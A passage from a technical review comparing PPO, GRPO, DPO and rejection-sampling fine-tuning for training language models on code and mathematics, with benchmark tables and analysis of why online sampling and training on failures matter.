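For code, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama models of three sizes on APPS, then trained them further with PPO or iterated DPO. In PPO, a program earned a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The table gives pass@5, and its last column averages the three difficulty levels, weighted by their number of test problems (1,000, 3,000 and 1,000).

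| Size | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| 7B | Iterated DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 6.5% |
| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% | 10.9% |
| 13B | Supervised | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% | 12.7% |
| 13B | Iterated DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% | 12.0% |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% | 15.1% |
| 34B | Supervised | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 14.6% |
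| 34B | Iterated DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 13.2% |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.5% |

PPO made no measurable difference at 7 billion parameters, but it added 2.4 points at 13 billion and 6.9 at 34 billion. At the largest size, it more than doubled the score on the hardest problems. A larger model has more to learn from because it finds passing programs for more problems, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gains, since the three supervised models scored within about three points of each other before PPO.

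Iterated DPO made the model worse at every size in this table, but the decline at 13 billion parameters is doubtful. In another experiment with that model, Xu and colleagues report 12.8% for DPO, level with supervised training.

They also trained the 34-billion-parameter model on CodeContests. For each problem, they sampled 1,000 programs from the model, ran them on the public tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten to the hidden tests. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the test problems, the PPO model 22.4%, and the iterated DPO model only 3.2%. DeepMind's larger AlphaCode model solved 16.4%. The benchmark has 165 test problems, so the PPO model solved 12 more than the supervised model.

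DPO without iteration solved no problems. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs that came with the dataset, and after one pass the model wrote meaningless fragments of code.

### How much PPO's settings matter

Xu and colleagues started with a basic version of PPO that learned from 64 samples at a time, then added three changes one after another. The dialogue column is for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the other columns are for the 34-billion-parameter model.

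| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS introductory, pass@5 | APPS competition, pass@5 | CodeContests, pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

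Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so that the size of the updates does not depend on the scale of the rewards. Larger batches matter because passing programs are rare. At a pass rate of 4%, a batch of 64 contains two or three passing programs, while a batch of 512 contains about 20. The last change lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, because with a fixed reference the KL penalty restricts the policy more and more as it improves.

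All three changes together added only 0.012 to the reward on dialogue, but they determined which method won on APPS. Iterated DPO scored 34.2% on introductory problems, 16 points above basic PPO and 10 points below tuned PPO. A group that had tested only basic PPO would have reported that DPO beats PPO on code. Any claim that a simpler method matches PPO therefore means little without evidence that the PPO baseline was well tuned, starting with evidence that it improved on the supervised model.

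Whether the basic version improved the model on CodeContests depends on the metric. It raised pass@10 from 0.9% to 4.3% but lowered pass@1,000 from 12.0% to 7.7%. The model became better at solving a problem within a few attempts but wrote a narrower range of programs.

Other settings had smaller effects. With the 13-billion-parameter model on APPS, PPO scored 13.0% without a KL penalty and 15.1% with $\beta = 0.1$. Since the penalty lowers the pass rate of the policy that PPO aims for, it must have helped the model get closer to that policy or generalize to new problems. DPO scored between 12.0% and 12.6% for every value of $\beta$ that Xu and colleagues tried.

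DPO depended far more than PPO on the starting model. When training began from the pre-trained 13-billion-parameter model, without supervised fine-tuning, PPO still reached 13.8%, above the supervised model's 12.7%, but DPO fell to 0.24%.

The critic's design also affects the outcome. *RLEF*, which used PPO to train Llama models to revise their programs after seeing test results, compared a critic that makes one prediction per token with one that makes a single prediction per answer. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 13.7% on CodeContests with the per-token critic and 16.0% with the per-answer critic, even though crediting individual tokens is supposed to be one of a critic's main advantages.

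### The pairs that DPO learned from

In the DPO experiments on code, many of the preferred programs must have come from the dataset instead of the model, which probably hurt the results. For each APPS problem, Xu and colleagues sampled five programs and tested them. When none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred program. The supervised models' pass@5 was only 11% to 15% on the test problems. If the training problems were about as hard for these models, more than four in five preferred programs came from the dataset. The true share may be lower, because the models could have learned some of the training solutions during supervised fine-tuning.

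In such a pair, the policy wrote the failing program but not the passing one. DPO can reduce its loss by making the policy's own style less likely, whether or not the code is correct. The collapse on CodeContests, where every pair came from the dataset, fits this explanation. Miao and colleagues also warn against training DPO on programs from other models.

The training schedules were unequal too. PPO ran for 16 epochs and sampled new programs throughout, while DPO ran for only one because its performance had already begun to fall. However, the DPO runs had correct solutions to problems that the model couldn't solve, and the PPO runs didn't. A better-designed method might have turned those solutions into an advantage.

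DPO can work on code when the pairs come from the model itself. Jiao, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback*, trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on pairs of its own programs. Many of the problems had no human-written tests, so a language model wrote the test inputs, and the most common output among several sampled programs served as the expected answer. Because these tests could be wrong, the preferred program only had to pass a high enough share of them and clearly more than the rejected one did. The model's score on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent contest problems, rose from 21.1% to 24.6%. Jiao and colleagues did not run PPO, so their experiment shows that Xu and colleagues' DPO results were not inevitable, but it does not show that DPO would have matched PPO.

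Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared the two methods on data matched as closely as possible. They trained a 13-billion-parameter chat model on each of five preference datasets, with DPO and, separately, with PPO guided by a reward model trained on the same dataset. On average, PPO scored 0.7 points higher overall and 2.9 points higher on HumanEval and MBPP with extra tests. DPO lowered the average coding score from 45.1 to 43.5, which accounts for more than half of the coding gap, while PPO raised it to 46.4. However, the preference data was mostly about chat, and neither method used tests in training.

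### Selection against PPO

Xu and colleagues left out rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but *RLEF* included it. *RLEF* had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model make 100 attempts at each CodeContests training problem, with up to three programs per attempt and feedback from the public tests between programs. It kept the 313,639 successful attempts and fine-tuned on the final program of each.

Selection barely changed the 70-billion-parameter model's score on the test problems, from 27.5% to 27.2%, whereas PPO raised it to 40.1%. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 10.0% with selection and 16.0% with PPO, even though selection trained it on the larger model's successes.

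The amount of sampling can't explain much of this gap, since selection drew about 1.3 million attempts and PPO about 2 million for the larger model. But selection sampled only once, from the starting model, so it could not learn from later improvements. It also kept every success, an average of 25 per problem, and easy problems probably supplied far more than their share of these. Selection would have competed better with PPO if it had run for several rounds with a limit on successes per problem.

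Much of PPO's gain also came from learning to use the feedback. The team used PPO to train the models to write a single program without feedback. With three independent tries at each problem, the larger model's score rose only from 25.9% to 27.3%, and the smaller model's fell from 11.6% to 9.9%. This task is closer to the one Xu and colleagues studied, and PPO again did not improve the smaller model. PPO's large advantage over selection in *RLEF* may therefore not carry over to models that write a single program without feedback.

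Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) compared more methods in *Policy Filtration for RLHF to Mitigate Noise in Reward Models*. Every method started from the same supervised model, a DeepSeek code model with 6.7 billion parameters. Their LeetCode benchmark has 160 contest problems.

| Method | HumanEval | MBPP | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 74.2% | 70.8% | 15.2% |
| RAFT | 76.9% | 71.3% | 17.8% |
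| Iterated DPO | 78.1% | 74.8% | 23.8% |
| BOND | 80.8% | 75.2% | 30.0% |
| PPO, standard | 78.1% | 73.8% | 25.2% |
| PPO, several samples per problem | 80.2% | 75.0% | 29.8% |
| PPO, best sample plus a random other | 82.9% | 75.9% | 33.0% |

Like RAFT, BOND trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples. It matched PPO on all three benchmarks until Zhang and colleagues improved PPO with their own filter. Unlike RAFT, BOND uses a loss that combines the forward and reverse KL divergences, and adding the reverse divergence should help on pass@1, the measure used here. BOND also repeated its training four times with updated samples, which could account for some of its lead.

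The filter reweights the samples PPO learns from, giving half the weight to the best sample for each problem and spreading the rest over the others. Keeping only the best sample lowered PPO's LeetCode score to 16.8%, little better than supervised training. PPO evidently needs some bad samples, whereas BOND does well by imitating good ones.

These results are the best evidence that a selection method can match PPO on code, but they don't establish whether one can when tests provide the reward. A learned reward model scored the programs, and Zhang and colleagues designed their filter around its errors. They also reported each method's best score over five epochs on the benchmark itself, which inflates all the figures and favours methods whose scores fluctuate. None of these later studies compared RRHF or RRTF with PPO using tests as the reward, so the ranking loss itself remains untested against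 PPO in the setting for which Shen and colleagues proposed it.

Models have also changed a great deal since CodeLlama. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026), most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Adding GRPO raised the resulting model's score from 46.7% to 48.5% on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics and from 47.3% to 51.0% on a university-level contest. Reinforcement learning without the supervised stage also improved the model, but it could not replace that stage within the available training budget. One likely reason is that a single answer could run to 255,000 tokens but received only one pass-or-fail result.

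## Comparisons with GRPO, the method that has largely replaced PPO

Most recent comparisons use GRPO rather than PPO as the online baseline. DeepSeek used GRPO to train its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Xiong and colleagues note that many other groups then adopted it, often without checking it against the alternatives. In mathematics, selection and DPO came close to GRPO when they trained on fresh samples from the current model, but fell behind when they relied on samples drawn once before training.

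The most careful of these experiments used mathematics problems and counting puzzles rather than code. To check a solution to one of these problems or puzzles, a program only has to compare the final answer with the known one. The main evidence on code is Zhan and colleagues' experiment on repairing programs, in which GRPO beat both selection and DPO.

### Selection with fresh samples

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT, a selection method, with PPO and GRPO on a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. At each iteration of RAFT and GRPO, the current model wrote four solutions to each of 1,024 problems. Solutions received a reward of 1 if the final answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong. RAFT then fine-tuned the model on only the correct solutions. The table gives the average accuracy of sampled solutions on three benchmarks.

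| Method | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | Llama 3.2, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| Iterated DPO | 48.8% | – |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT scored within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model and within 1.0 on the Llama model. This is the most direct evidence that repeated selection can match PPO when a checker supplies the reward. The team tuned the settings of every method, which matters because PPO's result can depend heavily on them. But they didn't report how much scores varied between training runs, so differences of about a point could be chance. PPO was also a weaker baseline than GRPO, which scored 3.8 points higher than PPO on the Qwen model.

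RAFT++ closed most of the remaining distance to GRPO with one change to the loss. RAFT makes more than one update on each batch, so after the first update the samples come from a slightly older policy. RAFT++ therefore uses PPO's probability ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$ for each token of a correct solution and maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\big) = \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\epsilon).$$

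The simpler form on the right holds because the lower limit has no effect when every weight is positive. This is PPO's objective with an advantage of 1 for every token of a correct solution and 0 for every token of a wrong one. As in PPO, a token stops contributing to a batch's gradient once its ratio reaches $1+\epsilon$, whereas plain RAFT would keep raising its probability towards 1.

The improvement depends on clipping. When Xiong and colleagues used the ratio without clipping, the model did worse than with plain RAFT. They suspect that clipping is rarely needed, but that without it the few tokens whose ratios move far from 1 can destabilise training.

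### How often to refresh the samples

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the age of the samples directly. They trained a Llama 3.1 chat model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics, using DPO on pairs of its own solutions. For each problem, they paired a random correct solution with a random wrong one, skipping problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong. A copy of the model generated the solutions, and they replaced it with the latest version after a set number of updates. At 64 problems per update, a copy replaced every 100 updates generates solutions to 6,400 problems.

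| Method | Updates between refreshes | MATH-500 | NuminaMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 33.9% |
| Offline DPO | never refreshed | 53.7% | 36.4% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% |

Offline DPO achieved about half of online DPO's improvement, and refreshing every 100 updates was enough to recover the rest. The small differences among the refreshed versions, and between them and GRPO, are within or close to the evaluation noise. GRPO's result depended on its group size. It scored 55.7% on MATH-500 with four samples per problem instead of eight, and 57.6% with twelve.

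Fresh samples may not explain all of the improvement, because the refreshed runs also updated DPO's reference model, while the offline run kept it fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues found that online DPO with a fixed reference model was prone to collapse into very short answers, with lower accuracy. Xu and colleagues had also improved PPO on code by updating its reference model during training.

With fresh pairs, two other proposed improvements to DPO made little difference. Adding a fine-tuning term for the correct solution didn't help, probably because the probability of correct solutions didn't fall much even without it. Pairing every correct solution with every wrong one performed about as well as using one random pair.

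The refresh interval that works depends on the amount of data. Lanchantin and colleagues also trained on 1,000 chat prompts, with a reward model as the judge. With so few prompts, refreshing every 100 updates meant going through the dataset about three times on old samples, and training was too unstable. Intervals of 5 and 10 worked about as well as refreshing at every update.

Iterated DPO trailed GRPO by 7.5 points in the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, a gap that is harder to explain. They ran iterated DPO with different software from the other methods and started from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. Either could have contributed to the gap, so the result doesn't settle how well refreshed DPO performs.

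### Selection from a single draw

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares GRPO with selecting from samples drawn once, before training. The problems are program-generated counting puzzles. In a typical one, the model must take the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keep those divisible by 8, square them, reverse the digits of each result and report the median. The model was the 4-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3, trained with low-rank adaptation.

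For rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT), Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions to each problem from the starting model and fine-tuned it on the correct ones. GRPO sampled 8 solutions at a time from the current model over 300 updates. Chaudhry used three sets of training problems: 100 easy ones, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 problems in the mixed set that the starting model solved between one and seven times in eight attempts. Each score is the average of three training runs, with the most probable token chosen at each step.

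| Training problems | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so RFT barely improved it. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, because Chaudhry chose RFT's settings from 27 trial runs but used a published recipe for GRPO without searching for better settings.

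Before any training, Chaudhry registered the comparison on the 73 problems and the criterion for counting a difference as real, and the difference met that criterion. GRPO drew more samples than RFT on this set, but it led by almost as much on the easy and mixed sets, where both methods drew 19,200 samples. Chaudhry added those two comparisons after seeing the test results.

GRPO's solutions were longer and more often hit the length limit, which counted as a failure. Even if all of RFT's cut-off solutions counted as correct and all of GRPO's as wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a separate set of larger, longer puzzles, the limit cut off so many of GRPO's solutions that the comparison is inconclusive.

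Resampling closed about 30% of RFT's 10.9-point gap. Chaudhry ran three rounds on the 73 problems, sampling from the previous round's model in the second and third. The score rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, a gain of 3.2 points. That gain is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

Three refreshes are still far fewer than GRPO's 300. GRPO also learned from failures and used a higher learning rate and more samples, so the remaining 70% has no single explanation. RAFT, which resamples at every iteration, might have done much better on these puzzles.

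### Why hard problems separate the methods

Almost all the models solved more than 90% of the easy puzzles, so the differences had to come from harder ones. Chaudhry classed a problem as hard if the starting model solved it at most once in eight attempts. On the 100 hard test problems, the starting model scored 29.0% and the RFT models scored between 23.3% and 29.7%. The GRPO model trained on the mixed set scored 58.0%, and the one trained on the 73 sometimes-solved problems scored 52.7%.

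RFT's training data contained few solutions to hard problems. A third of the problems in the mixed set were hard, but they supplied only 595 of its 7,961 correct solutions, or 7.5%. Chaudhry kept every distinct correct solution, so an easy problem could supply well over a hundred while a hard one supplied a handful.

GRPO counteracts this imbalance by giving more weight to correct solutions on harder problems. When one of eight solutions is correct, that solution has an advantage of 2.65. When seven are correct, each of those seven has an advantage of 0.38, one-seventh as much.

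Xiong and colleagues' RAFT runs also avoid the worst of the imbalance, because each problem can supply at most four solutions per iteration. Capping the number of correct solutions per problem would have been a natural improvement to Chaudhry's RFT.

However, the imbalance can't explain the whole gap. The easy training set contained no hard problems to neglect, and GRPO still beat RFT there by 8.4 points. The model trained with GRPO on that set also scored 40.7% on the hard test problems, well above the starting model, so some of what it learned from easy problems carried over.

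### GRPO's implicit filter

Xiong and colleagues argue that most of GRPO's lead over REINFORCE comes from ignoring problems on which every solution is wrong. Their REINFORCE used a reward of −1 for wrong answers and subtracted no baseline. When a problem had four wrong solutions and no correct one, it therefore lowered the probability of all four and had no correct solution to make more likely.

To test this, they added parts of GRPO to REINFORCE separately, using the Llama model. Removing problems on which every solution was wrong brought the largest improvement. Removing those on which every solution was right did little by itself. Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, the other distinctive part of GRPO, gave almost no improvement. With both kinds of problem removed, REINFORCE matched GRPO, scoring 56.4% on the Qwen model and 28.5% on the Llama model.

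Skipping failed problems is probably not the whole explanation for GRPO's lead. Subtracting the group's average reward also gives an advantage of zero on problems where every answer is wrong. Yet in their own experiments, the version of REINFORCE with only that change did not improve, and it drifted further from the starting model.

The filter also gives GRPO no advantage over selection, which skips those problems too. For code, a developer can get the same protection in REINFORCE by giving failing programs a reward of 0 instead of −1.

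Chaudhry also asked whether selection could match GRPO if it trained only on problems that give GRPO a signal, and used the 73 sometimes-solved problems to test this. Chaudhry had predicted that filtering would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained on these problems than on all 100 mixed problems. Filtering didn't help, though the drop is small enough to be noise, so it may not have hurt either.

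Filtering in advance made no detectable difference to GRPO either, because GRPO already filters as it trains. On the mixed set, 26% to 29% of groups had eight identical rewards during the first 25 updates. That share rose to between 61% and 70% in the last 25, so most of GRPO's samples by then contributed nothing to training.

### Reliability against coverage

Training only on successes can reduce the variety of outputs that a model needs to keep improving. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but it slowed sharply after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. Entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster under RAFT++ than under GRPO. RAFT++ slowed as its entropy levelled off at a low value.

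A model with low entropy keeps writing similar solutions, so it finds fewer new ones to learn from. Raising the probability of one correct solution takes probability away from all the others, including correct ones the model hasn't tried. Lowering the probability of a wrong solution leaves more for the alternatives. GRPO does both, which may be why it kept improving for longer.

An experiment with the clipping limit supports the link between entropy and progress. For the Llama model, Xiong and colleagues raised the upper limit in RAFT++ from 1.20 to 1.28, which lets unlikely tokens gain more probability from each batch. Entropy then stayed more stable, and the model did better late in training.

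GRPO also reduces variety. Lanchantin and colleagues saw entropy fall substantially on mathematics under GRPO and under every version of DPO that drew its samples from an updated model. Offline DPO showed no such fall, but they measured entropy on the training samples, which for offline DPO always came from the starting model. They also tried rewarding higher entropy directly, but found it hard to keep entropy stable throughout a run.

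The effect shows up as a difference between reliability, the chance that one attempt succeeds, and coverage, the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts. Chaudhry measured both with randomly sampled solutions:

| Model | One attempt | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| RFT, three training sets | 51.2–54.4% | 94.0–96.3% |
| RFT, three rounds | 58.5% | 96.7% |
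| GRPO, three training sets | 70.1–77.1% | 95.7–96.7% |

GRPO made success far more reliable without raising pass@64. The small drops in pass@64 are within the uncertainty of a 100-problem test. The test can't rule out an increase on harder tasks, because the starting model already solved 98 of the 100 problems within 64 attempts, which left almost no room for improvement.

Part of the gain in reliability was unrelated to counting. Chaudhry trained one model with GRPO on a reward for stating a final answer, whether or not the answer was correct. Its single-attempt accuracy rose to 60.3%, higher than that of any RFT model. But when the most probable token was selected at every step, it scored 63.7%, below the starting model.

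GRPO greatly narrows a model's output, as shown by the gap between its scores with its most probable tokens and with random sampling. The gap was about 25 points for the starting model (67.3% versus 42.5%), 15 points after RFT on the mixed set, and less than 2 points after GRPO. GRPO is therefore most useful when a developer can make only one attempt, and may help much less when they can generate 64 programs and test them all.

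*ReCo* (2026) provides similar evidence on code. ReCo is a version of GRPO that changes how much each response and token counts, to keep the model from concentrating on a few solutions. It beat ordinary GRPO at every number of attempts on three code benchmarks, and its lead grew with the number of attempts. At pass@64, it led by 14.7 points on HumanEval and 7.5 on LiveCodeBench. Ordinary GRPO thus misses solutions that a model can keep under a different weighting, so online training doesn't inevitably cause the narrowing.

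### Evidence from code

In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) used RFT, DPO and GRPO as baselines for their own method of training models to repair programs. Their main concern was that rewarding passed tests encourages needless edits, but the pass rates also allow a direct comparison of the three. They trained Qwen3.5 models on 5,274 Python programs, each with a bug in a single line, and tested them on 1,205 others.

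| Method | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36.5% | 41.2% |
| RFT | 41.2% | 47.9% |
| DPO | 51.5% | 56.6% |
| GRPO | 55.1% | 63.9% |

RFT and DPO used 16 repairs per program that the starting model wrote before training. For RFT, Zhan and colleagues kept up to two repairs that passed the tests, preferring those with few unnecessary edits. For DPO, they ranked all 16 by a combination of test result and edit quality, then paired the best with the fifteenth and the second best with the sixteenth. GRPO drew six repairs at a time from the current model and used only the test result as its reward.

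GRPO outperformed RFT and DPO with fewer sampled repairs. It used about 63,000, from two passes over the training programs with six repairs each, compared with 84,000 for RFT and DPO.

The preference for tidy edits probably didn't hurt RFT's results much either. When Zhan and colleagues added a similar measure of edit quality to the reward in online training, the pass rates were 55.3% and 62.5%, close to those of ordinary GRPO. RFT trailed GRPO by 14 and 16 points even though it kept no more than two repairs per program, which prevented easy programs from dominating its data as easy puzzles had in Chaudhry's experiment.

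DPO did much better here than in Xu and colleagues' programming-contest experiments, perhaps because all of its training pairs came from the model itself. With 1,205 test programs and one attempt at each, every pass rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points. GRPO's 3.6-point lead over DPO on the smaller model could therefore be due to chance, but its 7.3-point lead on the larger one probably isn't.

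GRPO also did better in a less controlled experiment on making programs faster. *Afterburner* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2025) trained models to revise a program repeatedly, using measurements of its running time and memory. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning or DPO stopped improving after a few revisions, while the GRPO model kept improving and its pass@1 rose from 47% to 62%.

However, the models were trained on different data. The supervised and DPO models learned from existing solutions in a dataset, while the GRPO model learned from its own attempts. The GRPO model was also first trained briefly on 2,071 examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The result may be due as much to the data as to the algorithms.

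In *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, Light, Cui and colleagues (2026) matched GRPO on software-engineering agents without reinforcement learning. They had an agent attempt a task and then explain which decision had mattered and what it should have done. They fine-tuned the model on the explanation alone and repeated this with fresh attempts. The method doesn't involve selection, since they used explanations of both passed and failed attempts.

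This raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model from 44.2% to 49.2% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.0% for GRPO. That lead is six tasks, so the two methods are best regarded as equal at this size. With 9 billion parameters, the model scored 58.8% with this method and 55.8% with GRPO.

Explanations can also provide a training signal when every attempt fails, which neither GRPO with a pass/fail reward nor selection can do. Light and colleagues trained separately on two tasks that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. After 40 updates, the success rate was 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on the other. These rates are low, but they would give GRPO or RFT an occasional success to learn from.

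### Stale samples make failures more important

The results look less contradictory when each method's improvement is expressed as a share of GRPO's improvement over the same starting model. Where a row has two figures, they are for the two models, except in the DPO rows on mathematics, where they are for MATH-500 and NuminaMath.

| Method | Task | Samples | Trains on failures | Share of GRPO's gain |
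|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | Counting, mixed set | one draw | no | 20% |
| RFT | Code repair | one draw | no | 25%, 30% |
| RFT, three rounds | Counting, 73 problems | three draws | no | 27% |
| DPO | Mathematics | one draw | yes | 59%, 51% |
| DPO | Code repair | one draw | yes | 81%, 68% |
| RAFT | Mathematics | fresh each iteration | no | 88%, 84% |
| RAFT++ | Mathematics | fresh each iteration | no | 99%, 95% |
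| DPO | Mathematics | every 100 updates | yes | 107%, 110% |

When samples were drawn only once, the methods that used failures did much better than those that ignored them. RAFT++, which used only successes, came close to GRPO when samples were refreshed often. This fits the theory, in which one step of selection on fresh samples has the same expected effect as a simple policy-gradient step.

The table probably makes RAFT look better than it should. Xiong and colleagues scored randomly sampled answers, which also favoured selection in Chaudhry's experiment. Scored that way, RFT on the mixed counting problems achieved 34% of GRPO's gain instead of 20%, and three rounds of RFT achieved 47% instead of 27%. Some of the Qwen mathematics model's large improvement may also have come from learning to present an answer properly, which any of these methods can teach.

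The experiments also differed in the number of training problems. RAFT rarely reused a problem from a collection of 860,000, while RFT trained several times on its solutions to at most 100 counting problems. For a developer who has few problems with tests, selection may therefore be less competitive than the mathematics results suggest.

On code repair, RFT and DPO were both trained on a single round of sampled candidates, the condition in which these methods did worst on mathematics. Refreshing DPO's pairs about every hundred updates might close much of its remaining gap to GRPO on code, but none of these experiments tested this or compared RAFT or RAFT++ with GRPO using program tests as the reward.

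## Experiments on which candidates to train on

On code repair, DPO improved the model much more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) did when both used programs sampled once, before training. Other groups have also trained offline, but varied which model wrote the candidates, whether training used the failing ones, and how finely the tests graded them. A policy that can already follow instructions usually improves most when trained on comparisons between its own passing and failing programs. A weaker policy can improve more by imitating a much stronger teacher, which is largely what RRTF does.

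### The same passing programs, with and without failures

Miao and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models with DPO on their full pairs, and separately with RFT on only the passing programs, which allows a simple test of whether the failing programs help. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ use the same kinds of problems as HumanEval and MBPP but have many more tests.

| Model | Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP | MBPP+ |
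|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5, 7B | Start | 82.9% | 77.4% | 78.3% | 66.7% |
| | RFT | 79.3% | 73.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| | DPO | 87.8% | 82.9% | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7B | Start | 76.8% | 70.7% | 74.3% | 65.1% |
| | RFT | 76.8% | 70.1% | 71.7% | 63.5% |
| | DPO | 78.7% | 73.2% | 76.5% | 67.7% |
| CodeLlama, 7B | Start | 39.0% | 32.3% | 54.8% | 45.8% |
| | RFT | 36.0% | 30.5% | 55.6% | 45.5% |
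| | DPO | 42.7% | 34.8% | 57.1% | 46.6% |

DPO raised all twelve scores. RFT lowered nine and raised one, although Miao and colleagues write that it improves the models, but less than DPO does. For CodeQwen1.5 on HumanEval, DPO solved eight more problems than the starting model and RFT solved six fewer. Differences of that size can arise by chance on 164 problems, but DPO scored higher than RFT in every column for every model.

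Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *PLUM*, ran a similar comparison on six instruction-tuned models. They sampled 20 programs per coding instruction from the policy and ran them against tests that GPT-4 had written. Besides DPO, they used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which labels each program good or bad on its own and so needs no pairs. Let $r$ be the log-ratio of policy to reference model for a program, and $z_0$ an estimate of how far the policy has drifted from the reference model on average. With equal weights for good and bad programs, the loss is

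$$L_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} 1-\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the program passes,}\\ 1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if it fails.}\end{cases}$$

KTO raised the average score of all six models, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. DPO raised five and lowered one by 0.2 points. RFT, trained on the same passing programs as KTO, raised two and lowered four, with changes from +1.8 to −6.7 points.

RFT raised CodeQwen1.5's score by 1.8 points in the PLUM experiments but lowered it by about 2 points in experiments by Miao and colleagues. PLUM kept all the passing programs, whereas Miao and colleagues kept one per problem, and the two groups may also have used different sampling and training settings. So RFT doesn't always harm an instruction-tuned model, but its benefit is unreliable.

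### What the test filter contributes to RFT

When RFT helps, some of the improvement may not come from the tests. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026), Zhang, Bai and colleagues at Apple had models write one program for each of about 10,000 contest problems, then fine-tuned each model on its own programs without running any of them. All six models improved, and a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench.

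This is surprising because a model's own unfiltered samples should, on average, teach it nothing. If the samples come from the unmodified policy, the expected fine-tuning gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla\pi(y\mid x) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The Apple team, however, changed the sampling temperature and excluded unlikely tokens. They argue that fine-tuning then removes probability from wrong tokens where only one is right, such as a variable name, while keeping several options open where different algorithms would work. Changing the original model's temperature at test time did not have this effect and gave a best score of 43.5%. A gain from RFT can therefore come partly from how the developer sampled the programs, so measuring the value of the tests requires a control group of untested programs.

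Wei, Cassano and colleagues (2024), in *SelfCodeAlign*, included such a control. They had the base version of CodeQwen1.5 write coding tasks, solutions and tests, then fine-tuned it on 15,600 of its own solutions, selected in three ways. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 45.7% on HumanEval+.

| Solutions | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|
| Passing only | 65.2% |
| Chosen at random (24% passing) | 61.6% |
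| Failing only | 57.9% |

Training on failing programs alone produced a gain of 12.2 points, compared with 19.5 for passing programs. Some of the "failing" programs may have been correct, since the model also wrote the tests. But the pattern matches Slinko and colleagues' result for software-engineering agents. A base model has to learn how to answer instructions, and it can learn this even from wrong answers. The models in the Miao and PLUM experiments had already learned this, so they had less to gain from imitating their own programs.

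### Own programs against borrowed ones

To test whether it matters which model wrote the training programs, Miao and colleagues swapped the DPO data of two models. DeepSeek-Coder's MBPP score rose from 74.3% to 76.5% after training on its own programs, but fell to 73.5% after training on those of CodeQwen1.5, a stronger model. CodeQwen1.5's HumanEval score rose from 82.9% to 87.8% with its own programs and still rose to 86.0% with DeepSeek-Coder's.

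The PLUM team tested more lenders, using KTO. The table gives averages over HumanEval, MBPP and their extended versions.

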